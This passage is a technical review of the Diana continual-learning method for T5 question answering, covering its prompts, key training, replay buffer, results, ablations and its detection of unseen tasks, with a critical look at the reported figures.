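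The first version handled only question answering. Zheng (2022), in *Continuous QA Learning with Structured Prompts*, trained it on eight datasets in three formats. In the extractive datasets (SQuAD and NewsQA), the model copies the answer from a passage. In the abstractive ones (NarrativeQA and NQOpen), it writes the answer itself, and in the multiple-choice ones (RACE, OpenBookQA, MCTest and Social IQa), it picks an option. A year later, Dai and colleagues, including Zheng, published the same scores and added a second sequence of five tasks from decaNLP, a collection that phrases many kinds of language tasks as questions. The five are SQuAD again, film-review sentiment (SST), finding who did what in a sentence (QA-SRL), translating questions into database queries (WikiSQL) and tracking what a diner wants in a restaurant dialogue (WOZ).

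### What the model reads for one question

One OpenBookQA question asks what people call frilled sharks and angler fish because they live far below the ocean's surface, and offers four answers. Diana puts four kinds of soft prompt in front of it:

1. a general prompt of 20 vectors, which every input gets,
2. a format prompt of 40 vectors, which all multiple-choice tasks share,
3. a task prompt of 40 vectors, one for each task learned so far,
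4. five meta prompts of 20 vectors each, from a pool of 30 that belong to no particular task.

That makes 20 + 40 + 40 + 5 × 20 = 200 vectors, however many tasks Diana has learned. With context $C$ and question $Q$, the encoder reads

$$[P_{\text{general}};\; P_{\text{format}};\; P_{\text{task}};\; P_{\text{meta}};\; C;\; Q]$$

The general prompt requires no choice. Dai and colleagues assume that the format can be recognized from the input itself. This is clearly true of multiple choice, where the question lists its options. It is less clear for the other two formats, because SQuAD and NarrativeQA both supply a passage and a question, and neither input shows whether the answer must be copied or composed. If the format came from the dataset's label, Diana used information that most of its competitors lacked.

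Diana selects the other two kinds of prompt by key. The query is the average of the output vectors that a frozen copy of T5-base's encoder produces from the context and question. Diana takes the task prompt and the five meta prompts whose keys are nearest to the query by cosine distance. If the query is too far from every task's key, Diana uses a fallback prompt for the format instead of a task prompt.

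L2P could compute queries with its own backbone because that backbone never changed. Diana's backbone changes with every task, so Diana computes queries with a separate, fixed encoder, which Zheng explains keeps their meaning from drifting.

### Rebuilding the parameter count

Dai and colleagues report 222.90 million trainable parameters for T5-base and 223.84 million for Diana on the eight question-answering tasks. The prompt lengths and keys account for the difference of 0.94 million:

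| Part | Number | Vectors in each | Total vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Format prompts | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Task prompts | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| Fallback prompts, one per format | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Meta prompts | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Keys of the task and meta prompts | 38 | 1 | 38 |
| All parts | | | 1,218 |

Each vector has 768 numbers, so the 1,218 vectors contain 935,424 numbers, or 0.42% of the backbone's size. This total excludes the frozen query encoder because it has no trainable weights, but the system still has to keep it in memory. A ninth task in one of the three formats would add one task prompt and one key, a total of 41 vectors, or 31,488 numbers.

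### How the keys learn

Suppose Diana is learning a new task whose key is $k$. For each training example with query $q$, it minimises

$$\exp\Big(d(q,k) + \max\big(1 - d(q^-,k),\, 0\big)\Big)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance and $q^-$ is the query of the stored example from an earlier task that lies nearest to $k$. The first term pulls the key towards the new task's examples. The second pushes it away from the nearest old example until the two are at right angles, where the distance is 1.

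For example, if the key is 0.2 from a new example and 0.5 from the nearest old one, the loss is $\exp(0.2 + 0.5) = 2.01$. If the key moves so that these distances become 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to $\exp(0.1 + 0.1) = 1.22$. The lowest possible loss is 1. The exponential makes the gradient proportional to the loss, so the gradient is larger when the key is badly placed.

L2P only pulls its keys toward inputs, so the keys of two similar tasks can end up close together. In a test by Dai and colleagues where every input came from one of the eight seen tasks, Diana's keys identified the task for 75.35% of inputs, compared with 63.34% for keys trained without the push. The F1 score for Diana's keys, which gives each task equal weight, was lower, at 54.37, so the keys probably separated some of the smaller datasets poorly.

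While Diana learns its fifth task, the loss pushes the fifth key away from old examples, but no term in it pushes the four older keys away from the new examples. If the new examples lie close to an old key, they will match the new key only if it moves even closer to them.

Meta prompts belong to no task, so their keys have no correct position. Dai and colleagues want the keys near the inputs but spread out, so that every meta prompt gets some training. For the five chosen keys, the loss is

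$$\sum_{i} \max\big(0,\, d(k_i, q) - 0.15\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i,j} \max\big(0,\, 0.3 - d(k_i, k_j)\big)$$

The first term pulls each chosen key to within 0.15 of the query, and the second pushes any two chosen keys at least 0.3 apart. Both conditions can hold at once. If five keys sit evenly around the query at a distance of 0.15, the cosine between any two of them is $0.85^2 - (1 - 0.85^2)/4 = 0.65$, so they are 0.35 apart.

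This loss uses only the current example, so training on a new task could pull every key in the pool towards that task. Diana therefore also sorts the queries of its stored examples into groups, five for every task so far. For each stored example in a batch, it pulls the five nearest meta keys towards the centre of that example's group. While learning the eighth task, it sorts 350 stored queries into 40 groups.

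As in L2P, the answer loss trains the prompts but not the keys. Diana does not use CODA-Prompt's weighted sum, which lets the loss train the keys too.

### Fifty examples per task

After each task, Diana stores 50 of that task's examples. It selects the two examples whose queries are nearest to each of the 30 meta keys, then keeps the 50 of these 60 candidates that are closest to their keys. Because the candidates come from all 30 keys, the stored examples cover different regions of the query space instead of clustering around the most common kind of question.

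After all eight tasks, the buffer holds 400 of about 364,000 training examples, or roughly one in 900. Diana adds the stored examples to the new task's data and draws its batches from the mixture, so the share of replay is smaller when the new dataset is larger. If the eighth task is SQuAD, which has 87,000 training examples, the 350 stored examples make up 0.4% of the mixture, compared with 20% if it is MCTest, which has 1,400.

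### From true labels to inferred ones

Each training example comes with a task label, so Diana could always use the right task prompt during training. At test time, it has to infer the task and will sometimes be wrong. A model trained only with correct prompts would not have learned to handle wrong ones. CPrompt addressed the same mismatch for images by training the classifier with randomly drawn prompts.

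Dai and colleagues instead change the source of the label gradually. At step $k$ of a task, Diana uses the true label with probability

$$\epsilon_k = \max(0,\; 0.9 - 0.0003\,k)$$

and otherwise the task with the nearest key. (In 5% of cases it skips both and trains the fallback prompt.) The true label has to dominate at first because the new key starts at a random position. In one experiment, the keys identified almost none of the last task's examples correctly during the first 1,000 steps, since the older keys were already well placed. Inferred labels would have sent the new task's examples to old prompts.

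The probability reaches zero at step 3,000. With batches of 64 and five passes through the data, SQuAD takes about 6,800 steps, so Diana uses only inferred labels for more than half of the training. MCTest takes only about 140 steps even with a full buffer, and the probability is still 0.86 when training ends, so the schedule has little effect on the smallest datasets.

The schedule helped modestly overall. Diana averaged 55.93 on the question-answering tasks with it, compared with 55.15 when always using the true label and 54.16 when always using the inferred one.

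### AdapterCL, AFPER and ProQA

Dai and colleagues compared Diana with eleven alternatives, all on T5-base. Three of them have not come up yet.

AdapterCL keeps a separate module for each task and chooses among them without keys. In *Continual Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020) froze GPT-2 and trained one adapter, a small two-layer network added to each layer of the model, for each of 37 dialogue domains such as hotels and taxis. They ran each input through the model once with each adapter and picked the adapter with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For example, if the model gives each word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A hotel dialogue should have the lowest perplexity with the adapter trained on hotel dialogues.

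Choosing the adapter by perplexity was correct for 94% to 98% of inputs on those 37 domains, depending on the type of task, but for only 52.20% on Dai and colleagues' eight question-answering tasks. Conversations about taxis and hotels use different words, while several of the question-answering datasets contain similar questions about similar passages. The change of model may matter too, because GPT-2 predicts its input word by word and T5's encoder does not.

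AFPER combines replay with an elastic penalty. Mi, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced it as ARPER in *Continual Learning for Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*. They computed the importance of each weight from the stored examples alone, and scaled the penalty by $\sqrt{V_{\text{old}}/V_{\text{new}}}$, where $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ are the vocabulary sizes of the old tasks and the new one. If the old tasks used 4,000 words and the new one uses 1,000, the penalty doubles, because the model has more old knowledge to preserve relative to what it must learn. They also preferred to store examples that were easy for the model and that mentioned different details, such as a restaurant's address or price.

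Across six dialogue domains with 250 stored examples, 5.22% of the details in ARPER's sentences were missing or redundant, compared with 10.93% for replay of random examples and 4.26% for joint training. Most question-answering datasets have no such labelled details, so ARPER's rule for selecting examples cannot be applied to them directly. Dai and colleagues describe their version of ARPER simply as replay plus the adaptive penalty.

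The idea of separate prompts for format and task came from *ProQA* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2022). *ProQA* put soft prompts for domain, format and task in front of each question and trained them together with the backbone, after first pre-training the model on questions generated from Wikipedia. In a small test of forgetting, the model learned task A from 32 examples and then task B. Its score on A fell by an average of 9.9% with B's prompts, and by 4.3% with A's task prompt restored. The old prompt therefore recovered more than half of the loss, and the changed backbone was responsible for the rest.

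ProQA needs the task's name at test time, and Dai and colleagues supplied it. They used the same T5-base for every baseline, so their ProQA seems to have lacked the Wikipedia pre-training.

### Results on seen tasks

Each score below is the average of five runs, each with a different task order. "Forgetting" is average forgetting. The systems from experience replay down, except joint training, keep 50 examples per task.

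| Method | Question answering: average | Forgetting | decaNLP: average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 46.81 | 15.47 | 57.92 | 18.41 |
| AdapterCL | 48.08 | 13.29 | 64.25 | 12.38 |
| L2P | 48.15 | 13.89 | 63.76 | 13.47 |
| DualPrompt | 48.54 | 13.66 | 64.47 | 12.49 |
| Experience replay (ER) | 51.30 | 10.72 | 68.17 | 7.42 |
| DER++ | 52.01 | 10.05 | 69.10 | 6.86 |
| AFPER | 52.69 | 9.28 | 69.78 | 6.17 |
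| ProQA with replay, told the task | 54.00 | 7.27 | 71.26 | 5.33 |
| Diana | 55.93 | 6.75 | 72.70 | 4.25 |
| Joint training | 59.23 | – | 77.97 | – |

AFPER was the strongest baseline that wasn't given the task identity. On question answering, Diana beat it by 3.24 points, a relative improvement of 6.15% according to Dai and colleagues. Diana's forgetting was 2.53 points lower, a relative reduction of 27.26%. On decaNLP, Diana led by 2.92 points, or 4.2%, and its forgetting was 1.92 points lower. The relative reductions in forgetting look large because AFPER's forgetting was already low.

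Based on the table, Diana closes 73% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training on question answering and 74% on decaNLP. AFPER closes 47% and 59%.

Most of the remaining gap between Diana and joint training on decaNLP comes from WOZ, where the model has to reproduce a diner's wishes exactly. Diana scored 65.06 on WOZ, and joint training scored 82.57. On each of the other four tasks, Diana finished within 3 points of joint training. WOZ has only 2,500 training examples, but Dai and colleagues don't examine why Diana lags there.

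L2P and DualPrompt scored less than 2 points above sequential fine-tuning on question answering, and both forgot almost as much as it did. Dai and colleagues list more than 223 million trainable parameters for each, so both trained all of T5-base as well as the prompts. The published designs keep the backbone frozen, so these results don't test those designs.

With replay, Diana also beat ProQA by 1.93 points on question answering and 1.44 on decaNLP, although ProQA was given the task of every test input and Diana had to infer it. Without replay, ProQA scored higher than Diana, by 50.69 to 50.30 on question answering and 66.70 to 66.14 on decaNLP.

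Dai and colleagues report that Diana's leads over the baselines are statistically significant, but they don't report how much the scores varied between runs. They also chose Diana's settings using one of the five task orders included in the averages, which may favour it slightly.

### Which parts do the work

Dai and colleagues removed Diana's parts one at a time and repeated the question-answering experiment:

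| Version of Diana | Average performance | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.93 | 6.75 |
| Backbone frozen, only prompts trained | 46.76 | 4.71 |
| No buffer | 50.30 | 12.68 |
| No meta prompts | 53.46 | 8.56 |
| No task prompts | 53.87 | 8.50 |
| No format prompts | 55.11 | 7.03 |
| No general prompt | 55.47 | 6.93 |
| Task keys without the push from old examples | 54.97 | 7.66 |
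| Meta keys without the pull towards the query | 54.70 | 7.54 |
| Meta keys without the push from one another | 55.24 | 6.91 |
| Meta keys without the pull towards stored groups | 55.02 | 7.41 |

Training the backbone matters most to Diana's performance. With the backbone frozen, Diana scored 46.76, almost the same as sequential fine-tuning without prompts. It forgot less but also learned less. Lester and colleagues had found that prompt tuning falls behind full fine-tuning on small models, and T5-base is small. Unlike Progressive Prompts, this version still had some forgetting, because later tasks retrain the general, format and meta prompts, and each new key makes routing harder.

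Removing the buffer caused the second-largest drop, 5.63 points. Diana replays old examples from the buffer, and also uses it for the examples that push the task keys away and the groups that hold the meta keys in place. Removing either of these last two uses lowered the score by less than a point, so most of the buffer's benefit comes from ordinary replay. Experience replay with no prompts scored 51.30, a point higher than Diana with all its prompts and no buffer.

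Prompts and replay protect different knowledge on question answering. Compared with sequential fine-tuning, replay alone added 4.49 points and Diana without its replay buffer added 3.49, while the full system added 9.12, slightly more than the sum. On decaNLP, replay alone added 10.25 points and the prompts alone added 8.22, but both together added 14.78, so the gains overlapped.

On WikiSQL, replaying 50 stored examples restored most of the backbone's lost ability to write database queries, which a 40-vector prompt without replay did not do. None of the other four decaNLP tasks has queries as answers. Sequential fine-tuning ended with a score of 19.70. Methods without a replay buffer scored between 33 and 38, including Diana without its buffer and even ProQA, which was given the task's name. Experience replay reached 47.96 and the complete Diana 51.09, close to joint training at 53.65.

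Removing the meta prompts lowers Diana's score by 2.47 points, removing the task prompts lowers it by 2.06, and removing the format or general prompts lowers it by less than a point each. But the meta prompts make up half of the 200 vectors, so removing them also halves the length of the prompt. Separating the effect of choosing meta prompts by key from the effect of length would require testing a version of Diana that picks five meta prompts at random. Park and colleagues ran that test on image models and found that choosing by key added nothing. Dai and colleagues didn't run it, so their results show that meta prompts help but not that choosing them by key helps.

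The evidence for the task keys is a little better. Without the push from old examples, routing accuracy was 12 points lower and the average score 0.96 points lower. By the routing formula, this implies that a task's own prompt scores about 8 points more than a wrong one. The estimate is rough, since the keys also affect which prompts the model trains with, but it is close to the gaps that DualPrompt (9 points) and CPrompt (7 points) showed on images. If it holds, perfect routing on seen tasks would add about 2 points to Diana's score.

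Dai and colleagues also measured how widely the meta keys spread out. They found the ten stored examples nearest to each of the 30 keys and calculated what share of the resulting 300 were distinct. The share was 63% for Diana, 53% without the pull towards stored groups and 40% without the push between chosen keys. The keys did spread as intended, but this raised the final score by only 0.7 to 0.9 points. Differences that small are hard to interpret without a measure of the variation between runs.

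### What Diana costs to run

Diana took 1,108 seconds to answer all the test questions on four V100 graphics processors. T5-base without prompts took 523 seconds, so the query encoder and the 200 extra vectors roughly doubled the time. L2P and DualPrompt took about as long as Diana, at 1,013 and 1,147 seconds.

AdapterCL took 5,852 seconds, more than five times as long as Diana, because it runs every input through the model once per adapter before answering. Madotto and colleagues acknowledge that this time grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Diana computes one query and compares it with a list of keys, so an extra task adds almost no time. AdapterCL is also larger, with 39 million parameters for its eight adapters. Dai and colleagues count the whole backbone among AdapterCL's trainable parameters too, although Madotto and colleagues froze theirs.

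Training is slower too. Diana needs 1.05 seconds per batch and sequential fine-tuning 0.55. AFPER, which also has to compute its penalty, needs 0.95.

### Larger models

Diana's scores so far date from 2022 and 2023 and come from T5-base, a model with 223 million parameters. Dai and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment on a smaller and a larger T5, with DER++ as the only baseline:

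| Backbone | DER++ average | Diana average | DER++ forgetting | Diana forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 41.78 | 46.50 | 15.69 | 10.42 |
| T5-base | 52.01 | 55.93 | 10.05 | 6.75 |
| T5-large | 59.97 | 64.19 | 9.50 | 6.85 |

Diana's lead stayed between 3.9 and 4.7 points at all three sizes. Its forgetting fell by more than a third from T5-small to T5-base but did not fall further with T5-large. T5-large has about 770 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3-8B, on which Ye and colleagues tested LAPS. Sequential fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B still lost about 10 points per task, so forgetting remains a problem in larger models. It is not known whether Diana's prompts would still add 4 points to replay at that size.

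No other group appears to have published a run of Diana on a larger model. *Continuous Risk Prediction* (2024) also reports results for a question-answering model called Diana, with gains over AFPER of 6.15% in average performance and 27.26% in forgetting. These figures match the earlier ones to the second decimal. New runs with shuffled task orders would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the results don't count as an independent replication.

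## Diana's distance threshold for unseen tasks, and how well it works

In Diana, each task's key has a radius, called a decision boundary, and an input that falls outside every radius gets a fallback prompt. Dai and colleagues took their method of setting the radii from research on dialogue systems, which have to detect requests they can't handle.

### A radius for each known intent

Suppose a dialogue system knows the intents "book flight" and "restaurant reservation", and a user asks for the name of a song. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, wanted a system that labels the known requests correctly and marks the song request as "open". They first trained BERT to classify the known intents. The average vector of an intent's training examples became its centre. They then learned a radius $\Delta$ for each intent from the distances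 $d_i$ between its examples and its centre. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \begin{cases} d_i - \Delta & \text{if example } i \text{ lies outside the radius} \\ \Delta - d_i & \text{if it lies inside} \end{cases}$$

Examples outside push the radius up and examples inside push it down. The radius must stay positive, so training adjusts a free number $s$ and computes $\Delta = \log(1 + e^{s})$. The gradient for $s$ is

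$$\big(\text{share of examples inside} - \text{share outside}\big)\times\frac{e^{s}}{1+e^{s}}$$

For example, an intent with $s = 0$ has a radius of 0.693. If its four examples are at distances 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, one is inside the radius and three are outside, so the gradient is (0.25 − 0.75) × 0.5 = −0.25. A plain gradient step at the learning rate of 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues used raises $s$ to 0.0125 and the radius to 0.699, and the loss falls from 0.303 to 0.300. The radius keeps growing until it passes 0.8, where two examples are inside and two are outside, so the gradient is zero.

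The loss is the mean absolute difference between the distances and the radius, which is smallest when the radius is the median distance. Fully minimising it would leave half of an intent's training examples outside its sphere. An intent that loses half of its inputs can't reach an F1 above 67, but Zhang and colleagues report up to 88.58. (F1 combines precision, the share of a system's positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds.) Overlapping spheres may explain part of the difference, since the rule accepts an input that lies inside any sphere and then assigns it to the nearest centre. Zhang and colleagues describe the final radii as large enough to hold most known examples and don't discuss the median.

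For their tests, they removed some of the intents from training and put them back at test time as one open class. The table compares the F1 on that class with the best score among four earlier methods:

| Dataset | Intents known | Best earlier method, open F1 | Adaptive boundary, open F1 | Adaptive boundary, known F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests, 77 intents | 25% | 70.44 | 84.56 | 70.94 |
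| | 75% | 58.54 | 66.47 | 86.29 |
| OOS, 150 intents from many domains | 25% | 87.33 | 91.84 | 76.80 |
| | 75% | 81.15 | 83.92 | 88.58 |
| StackOverflow titles, 20 topics | 25% | 49.29 | 90.88 | 78.82 |
| | 75% | 44.87 | 73.86 | 86.80 |

The open F1 drops when more intents are known. Part of the drop comes from how F1 is calculated, because fewer test inputs are then open and each wrong rejection lowers the score more. Zhang and colleagues also shrank and enlarged the learned radii at test time, and every change made the results worse.

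### Diana's rule and its fallback prompts

Diana replaces the centre with the task's key and measures cosine distance. With $q$ as the query, $k_i$ as the key of task $i$ and $\delta_i$ as its radius, an input counts as unseen if

$$d(q, k_i) > \delta_i \quad \text{for every seen task } i$$

Otherwise it gets the task prompt with the nearest key. With three tasks and radii of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 (invented numbers), three inputs would go as follows:

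| Distances to keys 1, 2 and 3 | Inside the radius of | Prompt used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.35, 0.40 | Task 1 | Task 1 |
| 0.28, 0.22, 0.40 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| 0.32, 0.26, 0.40 | None | Fallback |

In the middle row, the input gets task 2's prompt even though it lies outside task 2's radius, because it falls within task 1's wider radius. Diana shares this quirk of the rule with the original method.

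Detecting unseen tasks is harder for Diana than detecting unknown intents was in the intent experiments, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained their encoder to separate the known classes, whereas Diana's query encoder is a frozen T5 that was never trained on the routing problem. Diana's classes are also much broader. In the intent data, each class was one narrow type of request, about ten words long, while Diana groups a whole dataset, such as SQuAD's 87,000 questions and their passages, around a single key.

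Diana has one fallback prompt for each format. These prompts have no keys, as Zheng explains, so only the distance test can select them. During training, each example has a 5% chance of getting its format's fallback prompt instead of a task prompt. That is about 4,350 examples for SQuAD and about 70 for MCTest in each pass through the data. The chance doesn't depend on distance, so the fallback prompts never train specifically on inputs that look unfamiliar. Dai and colleagues expect each one to learn general knowledge of its format.

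That knowledge is more general when more tasks share the format. Each format covers at least two of the eight question-answering datasets. But in the decaNLP sequence, the classification fallback learns only from SST, a set of film reviews. The text-generation fallback learns from database queries and restaurant dialogues, and is tested on the unseen task of summarising news.

### Why routing and detection are linked

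Diana uses the same distances to route an input to a task and to decide whether to reject it. Kim and colleagues proved that routing and rejection are linked by converting each into the other. If each task has a detector that gives the probability that an input belongs to that task, dividing these probabilities by their sum produces a task predictor. The predictor's error approaches zero as the detectors' errors do. Conversely, a task predictor's probabilities can serve as detector outputs with no greater error.

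Inputs from outside all the seen tasks need one more term. *Open-World Continual Learning* adds an entry for "none", equal to the product of each detector's probability that the input does not belong to its task, before dividing by the sum. Two invented inputs and three detectors show what this changes:

| | Detector outputs | Predictor without "none" | Predictor with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from task 1 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.71, 0.16, 0.08; none 0.06 |
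| Input from an unseen task | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05; none 0.80 |

Without the extra entry, the unseen input looks like a fair match for task 1, because dividing by the sum hides that all three detectors gave low values. Good detection of unseen tasks therefore implies good separation of the seen ones, but the reverse does not hold. Each of Diana's radii acts as a yes-or-no detector, and an input goes to the fallback when it falls outside all of them.

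Kim and colleagues tested the link only on images, and the foreign images all came from other seen tasks. They used HAT, a method that protects each task's weights with masks, on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. With HAT's ordinary training, a task's detector scored an image from its own task above an image from another task 77.7% of the time (this measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50%). Final accuracy was 41.1%. Training each task with a stronger detection method raised AUROC to 84.5% and final accuracy to 63.3%. But it also raised accuracy within the correct task from 84.0% to 92.0%, so better detection was not the only cause of the gain in final accuracy.

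The proofs also assume that tasks don't overlap, but text tasks often do. The SQuAD and Quoref examples that Dai and colleagues print both consist of a titled passage and a question answered in the passage. The proofs don't show that detection can be learned, either. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is learnable, but it assumes that detection is learnable.

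When Dai and colleagues added Diana's loss term that pushes keys away from old examples, and used a fixed radius of 0.35 for every task, routing accuracy on seen tasks rose from 50.53% to 64.86%, but accuracy on inputs from unseen tasks rose only from 58.48% to 59.67%.

### How often Diana recognised an unseen task

The test mixed the eight seen question-answering datasets with Quoref, Drop and Dream, which no system had trained on. A prediction was correct if it gave the right task for a seen input or "unseen" for any other input. One competitor was AdapterCL's perplexity detector, which classified any input with a perplexity above 4 as unseen. Dai and colleagues chose that threshold for this test using validation data.

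| Detector | Limit for "unseen" | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Unseen F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Above 4 | 58.64 | 62.98 | 26.14 | 59.84 |
| Keys trained without the push | Distance above 0.35 | 50.53 | 58.48 | 21.98 | 52.72 |
| Diana's keys | Distance above 0.35 | 64.86 | 59.67 | 24.17 | 63.43 |
| Diana | A learned radius per task | 68.81 | 62.16 | 35.70 | 66.97 |

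Diana had the best overall accuracy, but the perplexity detector recognised slightly more of the unseen inputs. Learned radii beat the fixed radius on every measure. Diana still treated about 38% of the unseen inputs as if they came from a task it had been trained on.

Diana's F1 of 35.70 is far below the 66 to 84 that Zhang and colleagues reached with 75% of intents known, although Diana's share of seen tasks was similar, at 8 out of 11. The F1 is also inconsistent with Diana's accuracies. All four overall accuracies imply that about 28% of test inputs came from unseen tasks. If Diana recognised 62.16% of those, an F1 of 35.70 means that it also sent about 71% of inputs from seen tasks to the fallback, where they made up three out of four inputs. But Diana routed 68.81% of inputs from seen tasks to the right task, so it can have sent at most 31% of them to the fallback, which would put the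 F1 at 51 or higher.

The perplexity detector's accuracy on seen tasks also looks odd. It was 52.20% when the detector had to choose a task and 58.64% when it could also reject the input, but an option to reject can only turn right answers about seen tasks into wrong ones. Averaging over runs that differ widely might explain some of this. Dai and colleagues report neither precision nor the number of diverted inputs, so it is safer to use the table to rank the detectors than to judge how well any of them works.

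### Scores on the six unseen tasks

What matters to a user is whether the model answers well, whichever prompt it gets. Dai and colleagues scored the final models on three unseen tasks in each sequence:

| Unseen task | What the model has to do | Sequential fine-tuning | DER++ | Diana | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | Copy an answer from a passage | 33.08 | 36.15 | 40.42 | 36.27 |
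| Drop | Count or calculate from a passage | 18.10 | 19.08 | 22.91 | 22.99 |
| Dream | Choose an answer about a dialogue | 55.36 | 60.17 | 63.03 | 62.60 |
| **Question-answering average** | | 35.51 | 38.47 | 42.12 | 40.62 |
| CNN/DM | Summarise a news article | 10.61 | 14.67 | 15.80 | 15.98 |
| QA-ZRE | Find a fact about a person or thing in a text | 36.50 | 39.74 | 44.74 | 42.12 |
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 37.12 | 39.32 | 43.53 | 40.07 |
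| **decaNLP average** | | 28.08 | 31.24 | 34.69 | 32.72 |

DER++, which replays stored examples and their scores, was the strongest baseline on both task sequences apart from joint training. Diana beat it by 3.65 points on question answering and 3.45 on decaNLP. Diana also led on question answering with other model sizes, by 5.33 points with T5-small and 4.57 with T5-large.

Diana also beat joint training by 1.50 and 1.97 points. Most of the 1.50-point lead comes from Quoref, where Diana was 4 points ahead. Joint training was slightly ahead on Drop and CNN/DM. Dai and colleagues take Diana's overall lead as proof that it handles unseen tasks effectively, but the jointly trained model was plain T5 without prompts. Diana puts 200 extra vectors in front of each input, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of these vectors from the benefit of detecting unseen tasks.

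The MNLI score is the easiest to compare with chance. Each question lists the three possible answers, "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", so random guessing would score about 33. Diana scores 43.53, which is 10 points better. With 20,000 test questions that difference isn't luck, but it is only 15% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. Sequential fine-tuning is 4 points above chance, and joint training is 7 points above. No system in the comparison can really do the task. The prompt that Diana keeps for unseen classification inputs had been trained only on film reviews, where the answers are "positive" and "negative".

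One of the unseen tasks, Dream, had a small influence on Diana's design. Dai and colleagues never trained on Dream's questions, but it was one of five datasets whose average validation score they used to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues were stricter in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), their extension of the adaptive boundary, and kept examples of unknown intents out of both training and validation.

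### No ablation isolates the detector or the fallback prompt

The paper's claim is that dedicated prompts for unseen tasks help Diana to handle them. An experiment that removed those prompts, or the test that selects them, would show how much they contribute. The unseen-task scores of the reduced versions on question answering are these:

| Version of Diana | Unseen-task score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 42.12 |
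| Keys without the push from old examples | 41.78 |
| A fixed radius of 0.35 for every task | 41.01 |
| No general prompt | 40.74 |
| No format prompts | 40.59 |
| No meta prompts | 40.04 |
| No task prompts | 39.66 |
| No buffer | 39.22 |
| Backbone frozen, only prompts trained | 32.87 |

On unseen tasks, Diana's learned radii scored 1.11 points higher than one particular fixed radius, which scored 41.01. Dai and colleagues label the fixed-radius version as Diana "without" adaptive boundaries, and they conclude that the boundaries improve unseen-task performance by a large margin. But that version still detects unseen inputs and gives them the fallback prompt, so the comparison only shows the effect of learning the radii instead of using that fixed one.

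Even that gain is hard to explain by better detection. Diana uses the radii only at test time, so the two versions train in the same way. The learned radii recognised 62.16% of unseen inputs and the fixed radius 59.67%, or about 2.5 fewer in a hundred. To raise the average on unseen tasks by 1.11 points, the fallback prompt would have to score about 45 points more than a seen task's prompt on those extra inputs, which is more than Diana's average on the unseen tasks. Either the two versions caught quite different inputs or much of the gain is variation between runs. The same calculation gives a plausible result on seen tasks, where the learned radii sent 3.95 more inputs in a hundred to the right prompt and raised the average by 0.45 points, or about 11 points for each of those inputs.

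Removing the task prompts lowered performance on unseen tasks by 2.46 points, more than removing any other kind of prompt. Dai and colleagues don't make clear whether this version kept the fallback prompts. If it didn't, their absence may explain the drop, but removing the task prompts also shortened every prompt by 40 vectors and changed how the backbone trained.

A clean test of Diana's rule would need no new training. The finished model could answer the unseen tasks three times, first with the nearest seen task's prompt for every input, then with the fallback prompt for every input, and then with Diana's rule choosing between them. If the three scores were close, the rule would be adding little. The existing results suggest that Diana's lead comes mainly from other parts. Freezing the backbone lowered the score by over 9 points, and every reduced version that trained the backbone still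 beat DER++'s 38.47.

### Unseen tasks that lie close to a seen one

When an input from an unseen task falls inside a seen task's radius, Diana gives it that task's prompt. Dai and colleagues measured the overall rate of this error, the 38% above, but not the rate for each dataset. The error may be harmless in some cases. A prompt trained on SQuAD may suit a Quoref question better than the fallback prompt, and Quoref is where Diana gained most over joint training.

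Recent work suggests that queries like Diana's are bad at spotting close relatives. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested a summarising model that had trained on XSUM, a collection of BBC news stories. One detector averaged the encoder's token vectors, as Diana does for its queries, and measured how far the average lay from those of the training texts. Their own method, AP-OOD, doesn't average. It learns several vectors that each pick out particular tokens, then compares those tokens with their counterparts in the training texts. The table gives the AUROC and the share of foreign texts that a detector lets through when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones:

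| Foreign text | Averaged vectors: AUROC | Let through | AP-OOD: AUROC | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM (news) | 68.95 | 92.16% | 97.48 | 12.88% |
| Newsroom (news) | 86.40 | 64.02% | 98.54 | 5.78% |
| Reddit | 98.64 | 2.43% | 99.88 | 0.00% |
| Samsum (chats) | 99.77 | 0.17% | 99.76 | 0.00% |

The distance between averages caught almost every chat but missed nine out of ten news articles from another publisher. Hofmann and colleagues explain the failure with a toy example. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each foreign text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no radius around the average can separate them. A learned vector of (1, 1) strongly matches a token in every familiar text but none in a foreign one.

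The perplexity of the model's output did worse than distance, with a mean AUROC of 63.75 over the four collections, compared with 88.44 for the averaged input vectors. In Dai and colleagues' test, by contrast, perplexity found slightly more unseen inputs than Diana, although their detector used different models and a different kind of perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues also had one familiar collection and a distance that accounts for the spread of the data, while Diana has eight tasks and a plain cosine distance. Their numbers therefore don't carry over to Diana, but averaging the input vectors should be a weakness there too.

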